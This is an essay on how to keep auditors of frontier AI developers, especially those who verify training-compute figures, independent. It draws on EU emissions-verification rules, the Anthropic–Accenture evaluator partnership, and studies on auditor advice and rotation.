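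The AI Frontiers essay objects that, under these schemes, developers would typically select and pay the organisations that certify them. This gives those organisations a financial incentive that may conflict with high safety standards. Banning fees that depend on results doesn't remove the incentive, because an auditor can still lose next year's contract. Brundage and colleagues accept this point and want research on other ways to pay auditors, with progress towards one by the end of 2026, before the industry grows much further.

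**Mandatory insurance.** The essay proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. Suppose an insurer charges $20 million a year for a policy that pays out up to $1 billion. If the chance of a full claim is 1% a year, the expected cost is $10 million and the insurer makes money on average. If a careless assessment misses a danger that raises the chance to 3%, the expected cost is $30 million and the insurer loses money on average. A private auditor who made the same mistake would still collect the fee.

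The Institute for Law and AI gives two further reasons why insurers act as private regulators. An insurer with safer clients can offer lower premiums and win customers from competitors. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the savings from any accident it helps prevent. This is why car insurers run safety training and monitor how customers drive.

CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't price AI risk properly because they can't currently see which models their clients run, how clients govern them or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers never built the means to check clients' security well enough to discipline them. CSIS is mainly describing businesses that use AI. Insurers of frontier developers would have only a handful of companies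 to study, but they would still need someone to inspect them.

Another problem is that the insurer in the example above pays at most $1 billion whether the damage is $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the difference. Many people who want AI audits worry most about very large disasters.

Insurance has a more basic weakness as a way to audit compute. An insurer loses money when a model causes harm, but not when a developer merely under-reports its compute. It would therefore have little reason to check the compute figure unless the premium depended on it.

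*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that developers pay into a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. The proposal is inspired by Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a brewery's steam boiler exploded in 1865. The paper's cautionary example is Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud.

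Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this at about $10 million to $50 million for a leading company, so five such companies would contribute $50 million to $250 million a year. For comparison, METR alone announced commitments of $71 million for six months. The fund would probably cover compute audits, which need smaller teams, but at the low end it might not support much safety testing as well.

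An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors, and approve methods. Koivula and Tlaie also want a protected channel for assessors to report interference, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

A fund keeps an auditor's income from depending on one developer's satisfaction, but it doesn't make auditors independent of the industry. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, to convene the founding members and provide the initial money. If contributions stayed voluntary, companies that disliked the results could stop paying. An auditor whose only income came from the fund would also depend on whoever ran it.

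**Appointment from a common list.** A public body would keep a list of qualified auditors and assign one to each developer. The developer could still pay the bill, because the auditor would gain nothing by pleasing it. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) suggests such a pool, with firms appointed according to their expertise.

Appointment has an advantage when auditors are scarce. In the earlier example, developer E signed with auditor Z and left A or B without an auditor. An appointing body that knew every conflict would assign E to another auditor. But appointment can't increase the number of developers an auditor can take on, so it would not help if Z were the only auditor A, B and C could use.

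The appointing body also needs some independence, because developers will have more reason to lobby a body that assigns all the auditors than any single auditor.

### Public auditors for the most sensitive checks

Stein and colleagues ask which audits governments should carry out directly. They compare nine auditing regimes, mostly in the United States, by who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. The regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, in the power grid and at government contractors.

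Public bodies did more of the auditing where the information was sensitive, compliance was costly to check, the risks were uncertain and outsiders could suffer serious harm. The researchers together call these conditions "criticality". Public bodies also did more where a few companies dominated the market. In aviation, they are heavily involved in all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only judge the auditors.

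Their decision rule has three steps:

1. Decide how critical each part of the audit is. The more critical it is, the greater the need for a public body or an auditor whom a public body appoints.
2. Where criticality is low, ask who can do the work efficiently, meaning who already has the staff, skills and access or could build them.
3. Match each part of the audit to a suitable auditor.

Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced AI models, especially tests that need access to a model's internals. Private firms under public oversight could handle governance and security audits, and tests that examine only a model's outputs. The researchers suggest that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the US might need hundreds of employees for this role, as in nuclear safety, though they call their estimate rough.

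The researchers acknowledge that they describe how existing regimes divide the work and do not measure whether the division produces good audits. They assume that a regime works well when its auditors suit the conditions of its industry. Governments might inspect aircraft closely because inspections prevent crashes, or because crashes frightened voters into demanding them, and the nine cases can't show which explanation is right.

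A compute audit doesn't fit neatly into the paper's categories of governance, security and model audits. Its four conditions give a mixed answer.

| Condition | A plausible rating for compute audits |
|---|---|
| Sensitive information | High, since the auditor sees chip numbers, efficiency and perhaps the model's size |
| Cost of checking | Medium, since the auditor needs internal records but the calculation is short |
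| Uncertain risk | Low for the count itself, although what a given amount of compute implies about danger is uncertain |
| Harm to outsiders | Indirect, because a wrong count lets a developer avoid safety duties |

This suggests that a public body could write the counting rules before training starts and decide disputed cases near a threshold, while private auditors gather the evidence. The public body might need only a few dozen officials, whereas Stein and colleagues expect safety audits to need hundreds.

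Governments have already built some of the necessary expertise. Stein and colleagues advise AI safety institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to focus on the most critical audits and to review the work of private auditors. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The experts must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, not only the one whose model they examine. Read strictly, this would exclude any firm that has a developer as a client, which in a market this small could be most commercial auditors.

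Public auditors don't need to win the next contract, but they face other pressures. A government may want its country's developers to beat foreign ones, or may itself depend on their models. Government salaries would also make it harder for a public auditor to hire engineers who understand large training runs. Brundage and colleagues want their oversight body to sit partly outside government so that it can offer higher salaries, which they consider critical when overseeing such a lucrative industry.

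### Where the views part

The three camps overlap more than their proposals suggest. Robert Trager, an Oxford researcher, is an author of both *Frontier AI Auditing* and Stein and colleagues' paper. Brundage and colleagues list government entities among the possible auditors, and all three camps want a public authority to have some role. Most of the remaining disagreement concerns five questions about how auditors behave.

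Brundage and colleagues think firms could keep advice apart from auditing by setting strict boundaries. The Evaluator Forum's signatories would stop a developer from embedding an evaluator with which it has any other significant business. California's AB 1405 specifically bans auditors only from reviewing their own work on the matter under audit, though it also has a general rule against relationships that would impair independence. The difference between these rules could decide whether there are enough auditors. If firm X is helping developer A with the safety of its chatbot, the signatories' condition could rule X out while that business continues, but AB 1405 might allow X to audit A's compute, because X had no part in counting it.

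Koivula and Tlaie would have assessors who work with a single AI company replaced after a set period, as the UK requires for the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues favor a broad pool of auditors over a small set who keep returning. Rotation helps if long contact makes auditors too trusting, but it hurts if a newcomer needs a year to understand the developer's systems. AI clusters and training methods change quickly, so experience of a developer may lose its value sooner than experience of a refinery. Rotation also requires more auditors.

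**Does payment bias the results?** Nobody defends fees that depend on the findings. California and Illinois rule out only those fees, while supporters of insurance, a pooled fund or appointment think an ordinary fee also causes bias if the client can switch auditors. They may be combining the effect of paying the auditor with the effect of choosing it. A developer could still choose a friendly auditor if someone else paid, but it would have little power over the result if it paid an auditor appointed by someone else. If choice matters more than payment, a government could appoint the auditor and still have the developer pay. Economists have studied changes of this kind in a field experiment on pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

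Brundage and colleagues want public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes, and California's IVOs will have to report funding changes to the state every year. Disclosure costs little and doesn't reduce the number of auditors, so it is attractive in a small market. But it works mainly by letting someone act on the information, and a regulator with no other auditor available may have to accept a known conflict. Bak-Coleman and others have similar doubts about AEF-1, the Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations.

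**Can repeat checks make up for weak independence?** Brundage and colleagues want to know how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence, and the Evaluator Forum's signatories want disagreements made public. Repeat checks suit compute audits better than safety audits, because two auditors with the same logs and counting rules should arrive at nearly the same number, while experts can honestly disagree about whether a model is dangerous. If there were six developers and each audit took a team of eight, a regulator could repeat two audits a year, chosen at random, with 16 more people, compared with 48 for repeating all six. The counting rules would still have to be set first, because two auditors who both accepted a developer's list of discarded runs could agree on a wrong total.

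## Whether auditors can be barred from advising the companies they audit

A ban on auditors advising the companies they audit must define which advice it covers and which firms it applies to. For emissions verifiers, Article 43(3) and (4) of the European Commission's verification regulation define both narrowly. A verifier may sell an operator many kinds of service, but it may not help produce the emissions figures that it will later check.

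### What Article 43 forbids

Under paragraph 3, a verifier must turn down an operator if the job would pose an unacceptable risk to its impartiality or create a conflict of interest. The paragraph lists two situations in which such a risk or conflict always exists, even if nobody can show that the verifier went easy on its client.

Point (a) covers consulting. A verifier may not help develop any part of the monitoring and reporting process described in the approved monitoring plan, which includes developing the method and drafting the plan or the emissions report. Point (b) covers technical assistance to develop or maintain the system that produces the emissions figures. A firm that installs the software that adds up a plant's fuel readings, or maintains it under a support contract, therefore can't verify the plant's emissions.

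In its non-binding guidance on the related system for buildings and road transport, the European Commission interprets the equivalent ban broadly. Advice on any part of the approved plan creates a conflict of interest, including advice on setting up the internal checks the plan lists. Some fuel suppliers in that system measure their sales with methods they already use for energy taxes. A verifier that advised one of them on applying those methods would also have a conflict.

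Both bans cover "any part of the same legal entity". A large engineering company can't let its consultants write a plant's monitoring plan while its verification department checks the result, even if the two groups have separate offices and managers.

The company might try to get round this by moving its consultants into a sister company, but under paragraph 4(b) a conflict exists if the operator received the forbidden help from another organisation whose relations with the verifier threaten the verifier's impartiality. The relevant relations are common ownership, governance, management or personnel, shared resources, common finances, common contracts or marketing, and payments for referring new clients. Suppose a consultancy writes a plant's monitoring plan and recommends a verifier, which pays it a €2,000 commission. The verifier would then have a reason not to criticise the plan, because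 the consultancy brings it customers.

Paragraph 4(a) applies nearly the same list, without the referral payments, to the direct relationship between verifier and operator, whether or not anyone has given advice. A verifier that runs a joint sales campaign with a cement company could have a conflict even if it has never discussed emissions with the company outside the audit.

The last items in these lists are joined by "and", so on the most literal reading a conflict would require every kind of tie at once. That would make the paragraph close to useless, since few verifiers share owners, managers, money and marketing with a client, and paragraph 1 already forbids ownership in either direction. It makes more sense to read the lists to mean that one tie is enough, but a verifier with a valuable client could dispute this.

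The named situations are only examples. The Commission's guidance adds the cases of a team member who owns shares in the company, a team member who worked there in the last year, and a lead auditor whose former employer installed the company's monitoring system.

### How long past advice counts

Article 43 sets no look-back period for advice. The one-year example in the guidance is about a person's former job, and the Commission gives no similar example for firms.

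The tenses in the article make this more confusing. Paragraph 3 applies where a verifier "provides" consulting services, while paragraph 4 applies where the operator "has received" them from a related organisation. Read literally, the article would let a verifier write a plant's monitoring plan in 2024 and verify the plant in 2026, but advice that a sister company gave in 2010 would still trigger paragraph 4. The Commission can hardly have intended that. The general rule on unacceptable risk should stop a verifier from checking a plan it wrote, as long as the operator still uses that plan.

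Guidance from EA, the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, sets a waiting period for firms that certify products, processes and services, but it doesn't cover emissions verifiers. Under *Consultancy, and the Independence of Conformity Assessment Bodies* (2020), a certifier that has carried out internal audits for a company must wait at least two years before certifying that company, and must then check that the old work doesn't conflict with the new.

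EA doesn't let certifiers help any manufacturer to design a product or set up its production controls, so there is no waiting period after such work. The ban covers even companies that a certifier will never certify, since it might favour those companies over competitors that it does certify.

### Where findings end and advice begins

Verifiers still have to tell operators what is wrong. Under Article 6 of the verification regulation, verification should give operators information they can use to improve their monitoring. Under Article 7, if an operator has made a significant change to its plan without approval, the verifier must advise the operator to get approval. The verifier can therefore describe a problem and refer the operator to the authority that must accept the solution, but it can't write the solution.

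EA applies the same distinction to each activity. A certifier may investigate why a product failed if the contract limits the work to diagnosis and the technicians commit not to recommend a fix. It may teach a standard course from a public list, but not a course built around one company's operations. It may publish blank templates that show what a technical file should contain, but it may not supply the contents. It may help write technical rules for a whole industry if the rules are public and apply to everyone in the same way.

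A glassworks that burns natural gas has to correct its meter readings for temperature, because gas takes up more space when it is warm. If its spreadsheet assumes that the gas arrives at 25°C when it really arrives at 13°C, the reported quantity will be about 4% too low. The verifier is allowed to recalculate the total, explain that the temperature is wrong and note that the glassworks' own checks missed the mistake. But if the glassworks asks for a corrected spreadsheet, the verifier has to refuse, even though it could probably make one in an afternoon. Otherwise its auditors would be checking a colleague's formula in the next year's audit.

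The problem is more serious for compute because the code that counts the operations can determine which laws apply. Suppose a developer pays a firm to write code that adds up the FLOP of every training job from its cluster logs. The code counts jobs labelled as pretraining, the main run in which the model learns from text, but misses those labelled as reinforcement learning. Pretraining used 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and reinforcement learning used 0.4 × 10^26. If the law counts both, the true total is 1.3 × 10^26, above the 10^26 threshold, but the developer reports only 0.9 × 10^26.

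If the same firm then audits the developer, its auditors might rerun the code and get 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP again. The match wouldn't show that the figure is right, because both runs leave out the same jobs. An auditor who instead calculated the total from the chips and the hours they ran would find 0.4 × 10^26 FLOP missing from the report. The firm's own auditors could do that too, but they would have less reason to doubt the code. If they found the error, they would also have to tell the client that a colleague had caused it to miss its legal duties.

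An independent auditor could tell the developer that its count leaves out reinforcement learning, but could not rewrite the code and then audit the new total.

A ban on advice is harder to apply when a developer asks its auditor whether an abandoned run counts toward its training compute. An emissions verifier can send a client to the authority that approved the client's monitoring plan, but a compute auditor would have to make up a rule and then apply it to the client that had asked. The ban therefore works much better if a public body can answer such questions.

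Article 43 also omits a kind of advice that would matter for compute. A consultant could tell a developer how to keep its training total below a threshold, for example by dividing one large project into three models. Neither of the two named bans clearly covers this advice, because it concerns what the developer does and how it presents it, not the counting system. A compute rule should ban it explicitly, since the auditor would later have to decide whether the three models were really one.

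EA's distinction between diagnosis and solutions also helps classify what METR and Faculty do for AI developers. METR was diagnosing a failure when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and it would remain eligible as an auditor if it left the repairs to OpenAI. Faculty's tests of Anthropic's safeguards would also count as diagnosis if the testers reported which attacks worked and Anthropic's staff designed the fixes. The distinction might be a little artificial in practice, because a good tester usually has ideas about the fix and an AI company will want to hear them. Neither job involves counting compute, though, so a compute auditor that did either one would not be checking its own work.

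### What happens when one firm does both

Some garages both inspect and repair cars. They could gain from failing a sound car, because the owner might pay for a repair. They could also gain from passing a bad one, because a grateful owner might come back for other work. A safety auditor that sells improvements to AI models would likewise be tempted to be too strict or too lenient. A compute auditor would mostly be tempted to be too lenient, because once the count is correct, there is nothing to fix.

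Researchers have studied the question most closely in financial auditing. Since 2001, listed companies in the United States have had to disclose what they pay their auditors for audits and for non-audit services. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) found that companies that bought relatively more non-audit services were more likely to meet or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts and had larger unexplained adjustments in their accounts. Both can be signs that managers are manipulating reported profits and that the auditor is letting them.

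Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew (2003) repeated the analysis with a measure that adjusted for each company's performance, and found no systematic evidence that the other services had compromised the auditors. DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) studied companies in financial trouble and found that auditors who earned more from other services were no less willing to warn that a client might not survive.

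Kinney, Palmrose and Scholz (2004) came closest to testing the ban in Article 43(3)(b). They compared companies that had to correct their published accounts with companies that did not, and found no significant link between corrections and the fees auditors earned for designing clients' financial information systems. Companies that bought more tax services from their auditors had to correct their accounts less often.

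These results make it hard to claim that advice always corrupts an audit, but they are weaker evidence that it is harmless. A well-run company may be more likely both to buy tax advice and to keep accurate accounts. Companies also correct their accounts only after somebody finds an error. If an auditor misses a mistake because a colleague built the company's system, and nobody else finds it, the researchers would count the company's accounts as accurate.

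A comparison can also show no harm because a specialist's advice prevents some errors, even if it makes the same firm's audit worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that 20% of compute counts contain a serious error when the developer works alone, and 5% do when a specialist helps. An independent auditor finds 80% of the errors that remain, while auditors from the specialist's own firm find only 30%. After the audit, 4% of counts still contain a serious error if the developer works alone and uses an independent auditor, and 3.5% do if the same firm advises and audits, so the two effects roughly cancel out.

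| Arrangement | Counts with an error | Share of errors the audit misses | Wrong counts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice, independent audit | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| One firm advises and audits | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |
| One firm advises, another audits | 5% | 20% | 1% |

Researchers who compared companies in the top two rows would find almost no difference, and might conclude that combining the roles does no harm. The ban is useful because it can move developers from the middle row to the bottom one, but that requires two competent firms. If there is only one, a developer must choose between its advice and its audit. A developer that gives up the advice ends up in the top row, with slightly worse results than before.

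In general, letting one firm do both is better than having no advice if

p₁(1 − d₁) < p₀(1 − d₀),

where p₁ and p₀ are the shares of counts that contain an error with and without advice, and d₁ and d₀ are the shares of errors that the adviser's own auditors and an independent auditor find. This covers only honest mistakes. A developer that wants a low total won't buy advice to make its count more accurate, and a firm that helped it find a convenient method would be the worst possible auditor.

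### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Accenture would be its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty leading the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the job includes testing models, attacking them to find flaws, assessing their alignment (whether they behave as intended) and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in capacity for such work. This work is not a compute audit, and Article 43 doesn't apply to AI companies. But Accenture was already a commercial partner of Anthropic, so the case is a good test of the article's wording.

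Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the companies would launch a joint product for chief information officers. *Accenture and Anthropic Launch Multi-Year Partnership to Drive Enterprise AI Innovation*, a press release in CIO&Leader, also describes plans to develop products together for industries such as finance and healthcare. It calls the partnership a major investment in "go-to-market capability", meaning the ability to sell.

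Paragraph 3 of Article 43 would probably not stop Accenture from auditing Anthropic. Their announced partnership is about getting other businesses to use Claude, which is a different service from building the system that Anthropic would use to count its compute or assess its models.

Paragraph 4(a) is a closer fit. Selling a joint product looks like common marketing and probably involves common contracts. Accenture has a conflict if one tie on the list is enough, but not if the "and" means that every tie must be present, because a joint business group doesn't give the two companies a common owner.

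The rules are also harder to apply if Faculty is a separate legal entity and signs the audit itself. Paragraph 4(b) extends the rule to a verifier's related companies, but only where one of them gave the operator the forbidden monitoring help. It doesn't mention a parent company that sells the operator's products. An accreditation body would have to rely on the general rule in paragraph 1, which bars a verifier from having relations with an operator that could affect its independence. That rule should be enough, but it takes more judgement to apply than a list does.

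So Article 43 would probably rule Accenture out, though its lawyers would have two reasonable arguments against this. The evaluators' open letter, published the same day as Anthropic's announcement, is clearer. It rules out "other significant commercial business" with AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and a joint business group with 30,000 trained staff is surely significant. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* also compares the partnership with the letter and says the relationship "deserves attention".

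The worry is reasonable even if everyone involved is honest. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe, Accenture would find it harder to sell the product it had trained thousands of people to use. The evaluators would know this without any pressure from Anthropic.

Anthropic argues, with some reason, that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help it evaluate the models. The arrangement is also not exclusive. According to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, Anthropic said it would name more evaluators within weeks and that Accenture would do similar work for other developers. If several evaluators see the same evidence, one of them may report what Accenture would prefer to leave out. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reports that Anthropic is also discussing pilots with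 METR and other nonprofits, which would pay for their own work.

A nonprofit's independence can still be disputed. The Straits Times reports that critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, doubt METR's independence because it has links to people who work for Anthropic or have invested in the company. METR says that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it. In a field this small, almost any experienced evaluator will have some tie that somebody can object to, so a rule has to specify which ties matter.

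Accenture's tie to Anthropic would matter less for a compute audit. A finding that a model used 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 0.9 × 10^26 might bring it under a state law, but it wouldn't give Accenture's customers reason to think Claude was dangerous. Accenture would still not want to embarrass a partner, but the sales at risk would be much smaller.

### Who would be left under a wide ban

Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before its partnership with Anthropic, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025). A ban on auditing commercial partners would therefore bar Accenture from auditing at least two of the six companies that signed the White House accord.

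Other large firms are in the same position. PwC, one of the world's biggest accounting firms, has a partnership with Anthropic to bring Anthropic's AI tools to finance and healthcare companies (PwC, 2026). Bain & Company, a management consultancy, announced its own in August (Bain & Company, 2026). Bain is an unlikely compute auditor, but PwC is skilled at tracing figures back to records, which most AI evaluators are not. AI developers use consulting and accounting firms to reach business customers, and each new partnership would remove a possible auditor.

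A wide ban would also let developers exclude auditors they feared. A developer could offer such a firm a sales partnership, and a firm that accepted would have to decline the audit. The developer's motive would be hard to prove, because developers routinely sign such deals for ordinary reasons.

EA's approach to competitors would be even harsher. Under Article 43, a firm that wrote one developer's counting code would lose one of six possible clients. If the firm also couldn't audit that developer's competitors, it would lose all six.

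The table compares how the rules would treat three firms that wanted to audit a developer's compute.

| Rule | Sells the developer's models | Wrote its counting code | Advised only on its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 43, if one tie is enough | Probably barred | Barred | Probably allowed |
| Article 43, if every tie is needed | Probably allowed | Barred | Probably allowed |
| The open letter's condition | Barred if the business is significant | Barred if the business is significant | Barred if the business is significant |
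| A ban on compute advice only | Allowed | Barred for a set time | Allowed |

### A narrower ban

The rule in the last row would bar an auditor from writing or maintaining the code that counts FLOP, advising on which runs count, drafting the compute report, or advising on how to stay below a threshold. Like Article 43, it would apply to the whole firm and its related companies, because an auditor may be as reluctant to expose a sister company's mistake as a colleague's.

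Two years would be a sensible minimum gap between advising a developer and auditing it, in line with EA's wait after internal audits. The ban should last longer if the developer still uses the firm's code or method, since the auditor would otherwise be checking its own work. It should also continue after the audit, because an auditor that hopes to sell the developer counting software has a reason to be lenient. The EU's Digital Services Act bans auditors of large online platforms from providing related services for 12 months before and after each audit.

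This would keep most of the protection against self-review, the main purpose of Article 43(3), while excluding far fewer firms. In the earlier example, where three of the four auditors had advised developers A, B and C, none of the nine exclusions would apply if the advice had been about safeguards or business software.

The narrower ban would not cover a firm that earns $50 million a year from selling a developer's models and $1 million from auditing it. A regulator could handle that case separately by letting a commercial partner do the audit only if no other qualified auditor is available. The regulator would have to determine availability itself, since a developer that prefers its partner has an incentive to report that nobody else was available. As more auditors enter the market, the exception would apply less often, without any change to the rule.

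Somebody still has to write the code that counts training compute. If Epoch AI, which probably understands the arithmetic better than most, wrote it privately for all six developers, it couldn't audit any of them. It could remain eligible as an auditor by publishing a single tool for everyone, much as EA lets certifiers publish general test protocols. Any mistake in a shared tool would affect every developer's total, so all auditors, including Epoch AI's, would need a second method that doesn't use the tool, such as an estimate from the model's parameters and training tokens.

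## Whether lead auditors should and could be rotated

An auditor can grow too trusting of a client even if the auditor's firm has never advised that client. The usual remedy for this familiarity threat is rotation, where someone else takes over the audit after a set number of years. The EU ETS requires the lead auditor to change, but the verifier can keep the client for as long as the client wants.

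### The limits for airlines and installations

Under Article 43(7) of the European Commission's verification regulation, a lead auditor who has done six annual verifications for an airline must stop "providing verification services" to it for three consecutive years. Article 43(8) requires the same break after five consecutive years with an installation.

Paragraph 6a applies to the whole firm. A verifier that checked the same client the year before has to consider the risk to its impartiality and take measures to reduce it. The regulation leaves the choice of measures to the verifier, which might send a different auditor to the site or ask a newcomer to choose which invoices to test.

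Paragraphs 6a and 8 are newer than the rest of the article and come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2020/2084* (2020). Its recitals don't explain why the limit is five years or why the break is three years.

The five-year count began with data for 2021. A lead auditor who has checked the same refinery every year since then did the fifth check in early 2026, when the 2025 report was due. The first compulsory breaks at installations therefore start with the 2026 data, which verifiers will finish checking by March 2027. The auditor can return for the 2029 data. It is too early to learn from installations whether the change improves the checks.

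The UK never adopted the installation rule. The new paragraphs applied from 1 January 2021, just after new EU law had stopped automatically becoming British law. As of late 2024, the UK's version of the European Commission's regulation still had the six-year limit for airlines but neither paragraph 6a nor paragraph 8. The same person could apparently lead the audit of a British power station for 20 years, subject to the general duty of impartiality. In a few years, researchers could compare the two systems to see whether the EU's rule made a difference.

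### How a one-year gap restarts the count

One national accreditation body asked a verifier to show who would lead its audits up to 2031. The verifier planned for one person to lead for four years from 2026, a colleague for one, and then the first person for another four. The accreditation body wanted to know whether it could require a three-year break after any period as lead, or at least three years' absence in every eight. European Accreditation (EA) answered in *Question about Rotation of EU ETS Lead Verifiers* (2025) that it could not, because the three-year break applies only after five consecutive years as lead.

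An auditor who leads a client's audits for five years and then takes three off leads 62.5% of that client's annual audits. Leading for four years and taking one off raises the share to 80%, so an auditor who avoids the three-year break this way leads 32 audits over 40 years instead of 25.

EA's answer matches the text, because paragraph 8 counts "consecutive" years. Paragraph 7's limit for airlines doesn't use that word, so a year off would probably not restart that count. EA's answer doesn't discuss paragraph 6a, which might still give an accreditation body a reason to object to the verifier's plan.

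Financial audit rules and guidance address this problem. The profession's international code, written by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), lets a partner lead the audit of a listed company for at most seven years. IESBA (2017) explains that these years add up even if they aren't consecutive. The EU also limits how long an accounting firm may audit a listed company, bank or insurer. *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), by CEAOB, the committee of Europe's audit regulators, recommends that a firm that leaves for less than the required four years should resume its old count when it returns.

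| Rule | Who has to change | Limit | Break |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU ETS, installations | Lead auditor | 5 consecutive years | 3 years |
| EU ETS, airlines | Lead auditor | 6 annual verifications | 3 years |
| International accountants' code | Lead partner | 7 years in total | 5 years |
| EU company audits | Key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU company audits | The firm | 10 years, with extensions | 4 years |

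A compute rule could close the gap by barring anyone from leading more than five of a developer's audits in any eight-year period. Under the verifier's plan, the same person would lead seven.

### What auditors miss when they return

The most detailed evidence on returning auditors comes from factories. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. One large auditing company carried out the audits, mostly for brands checking whether their suppliers used child labour, underpaid workers or blocked fire exits.

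Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 on average instead of 6.5. The researchers compared each factory with itself over time, so the result doesn't simply reflect better factories keeping the same auditors. They also accounted for factories fixing problems between audits. The auditing company assigned auditors by language and availability, which makes it less likely that it sent lenient ones back to particular sites.

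The researchers expected this result because returning auditors tend to look where they looked before and may come to see the factory as its managers do. But the researchers couldn't observe either process, and some returning auditors may have left out violations they knew to be trivial.

A 4% fall in the number of violations is small, but we can't infer from it how far off a returning compute auditor's total would be, because a compute audit depends on a few large judgements. If a developer's lead auditor agreed last year that abandoned runs don't count, the same person is unlikely to reopen the question this year, and the total could be anywhere from correct to 40% too low.

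The EU's rule also covers fewer people than the study, which counted any returning team member. Article 43 removes only the lead auditor, so an ordinary auditor could visit the same plant every year for 20 years. If a compute audit team had eight people and only its leader changed, the other seven would still know the client's staff.

### What a newcomer doesn't know

The same study shows why rotation can backfire. Teams found more violations when their longest-serving member had spent more years at the auditing company, although each extra year added less. In the researchers' model, the expected number of violations is proportional to

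e^(0.07t − 0.004t²),

where t is that member's years at the company. The table combines this with the 4% effect of returning to a factory. It sets a returning team with five years' experience at 100 and uses the published, rounded coefficients, so the figures are approximate.

| Team | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Returning, five years' experience | 100 |
| New to the factory, five years' experience | 104 |
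| New to the factory, three years' experience | 97 |
| New to the factory, one year's experience | 87 |

Rotation improves the audit if the replacement is about as experienced as the person who leaves. If the person leaving has five years' experience and the replacement has less than about four, the audit gets slightly worse. Emissions verifiers can usually find an experienced replacement, but nobody has yet spent five years auditing training compute, and the second-best person available might know much less than the best.

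An auditor's knowledge of a client is useful. Several managers told Short and colleagues that using the same auditors again could speed up an audit, because they already knew the site and its staff. A compute auditor would have to learn how a developer labels its jobs, which clusters it rents and how it restarts failed runs. If the developer moved its reinforcement learning to a new cluster, an auditor who knew the old arrangement might notice that the work had disappeared from the usual logs, but a newcomer might not know it had ever been there.

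Accounting firms often argue that audits are more likely to fail when the auditor is new to the client. *Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2019), a blog post by the American accounting firm Armanino, claims that audit failures are three times more likely in the first two years with a client. The post doesn't name the studies behind this claim, and Armanino would lose business if clients had to change auditors. Companies in trouble may also change auditors more often, which would make early failures more common even if new auditors were just as good. The figure is also about changing firms, so it may not apply to a new lead auditor in the same firm, who inherits the old files.

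A verifier can reduce the loss of knowledge by adding the next lead auditor to the team in the fifth year, so that they can learn the client's systems while the current one is still there. Similarly, senior members of EU company audit teams have to rotate gradually.

Even an unbiased auditor may need to rotate so that outsiders trust the result. IESBA points out that outsiders can see how long an auditor has worked with a client when they judge the auditor's independence. A government that relies on a compute figure can check this, though it can't observe how sceptical the auditor was.

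### Changing the person or the firm

A new lead auditor from the same firm may find it awkward to disagree with the previous one. Suppose a firm has accepted a developer's list of discarded runs for five years. If the new lead auditor rejects it, the developer may have to correct five years of reports, and the firm will have to explain why it approved them. The firm will also still want to keep the client.

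California's greenhouse gas rules went further and required companies to change their verification company every six years, according to Short and colleagues. A new verification company has no past opinions to defend, and the outgoing one has less reason to be lenient in its last year because it knows it will lose the client whatever it reports.

American regulators considered firm rotation for company audits in 2011, when PCAOB chair James Doty was still worried about auditors' enthusiasm for their clients. Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011) reports that Richard Hatfield, a University of Alabama professor who had studied both kinds of rotation, saw little to gain from moving from partner rotation to firm rotation. His view gives some support to the EU's choice, although it comes from a market where clients can choose among several large firms.

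Firm rotation would be much harder to apply to AI developers. In the earlier example with four auditors, developers A, B and C had all bought advice from W, X and Y, so only Z could audit them. If Z had to leave A after six years, A would have no eligible auditor in the seventh, even if Z had plenty of staff. Under firm rotation, every developer needs at least two firms without a conflict, each with the capacity to take it on when its turn comes.

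EU law on company audits contains a possible compromise. A country may let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company invites competing bids when the first period ends, or for up to 24 if two firms then audit the company together. The law's recitals suggest that involving smaller firms in these arrangements would help them develop. For compute, an experienced auditor could work alongside a newer one, so that a second firm was qualified before the first had to leave. But the developer would have to pay both firms, and the experienced one would be training a competitor.

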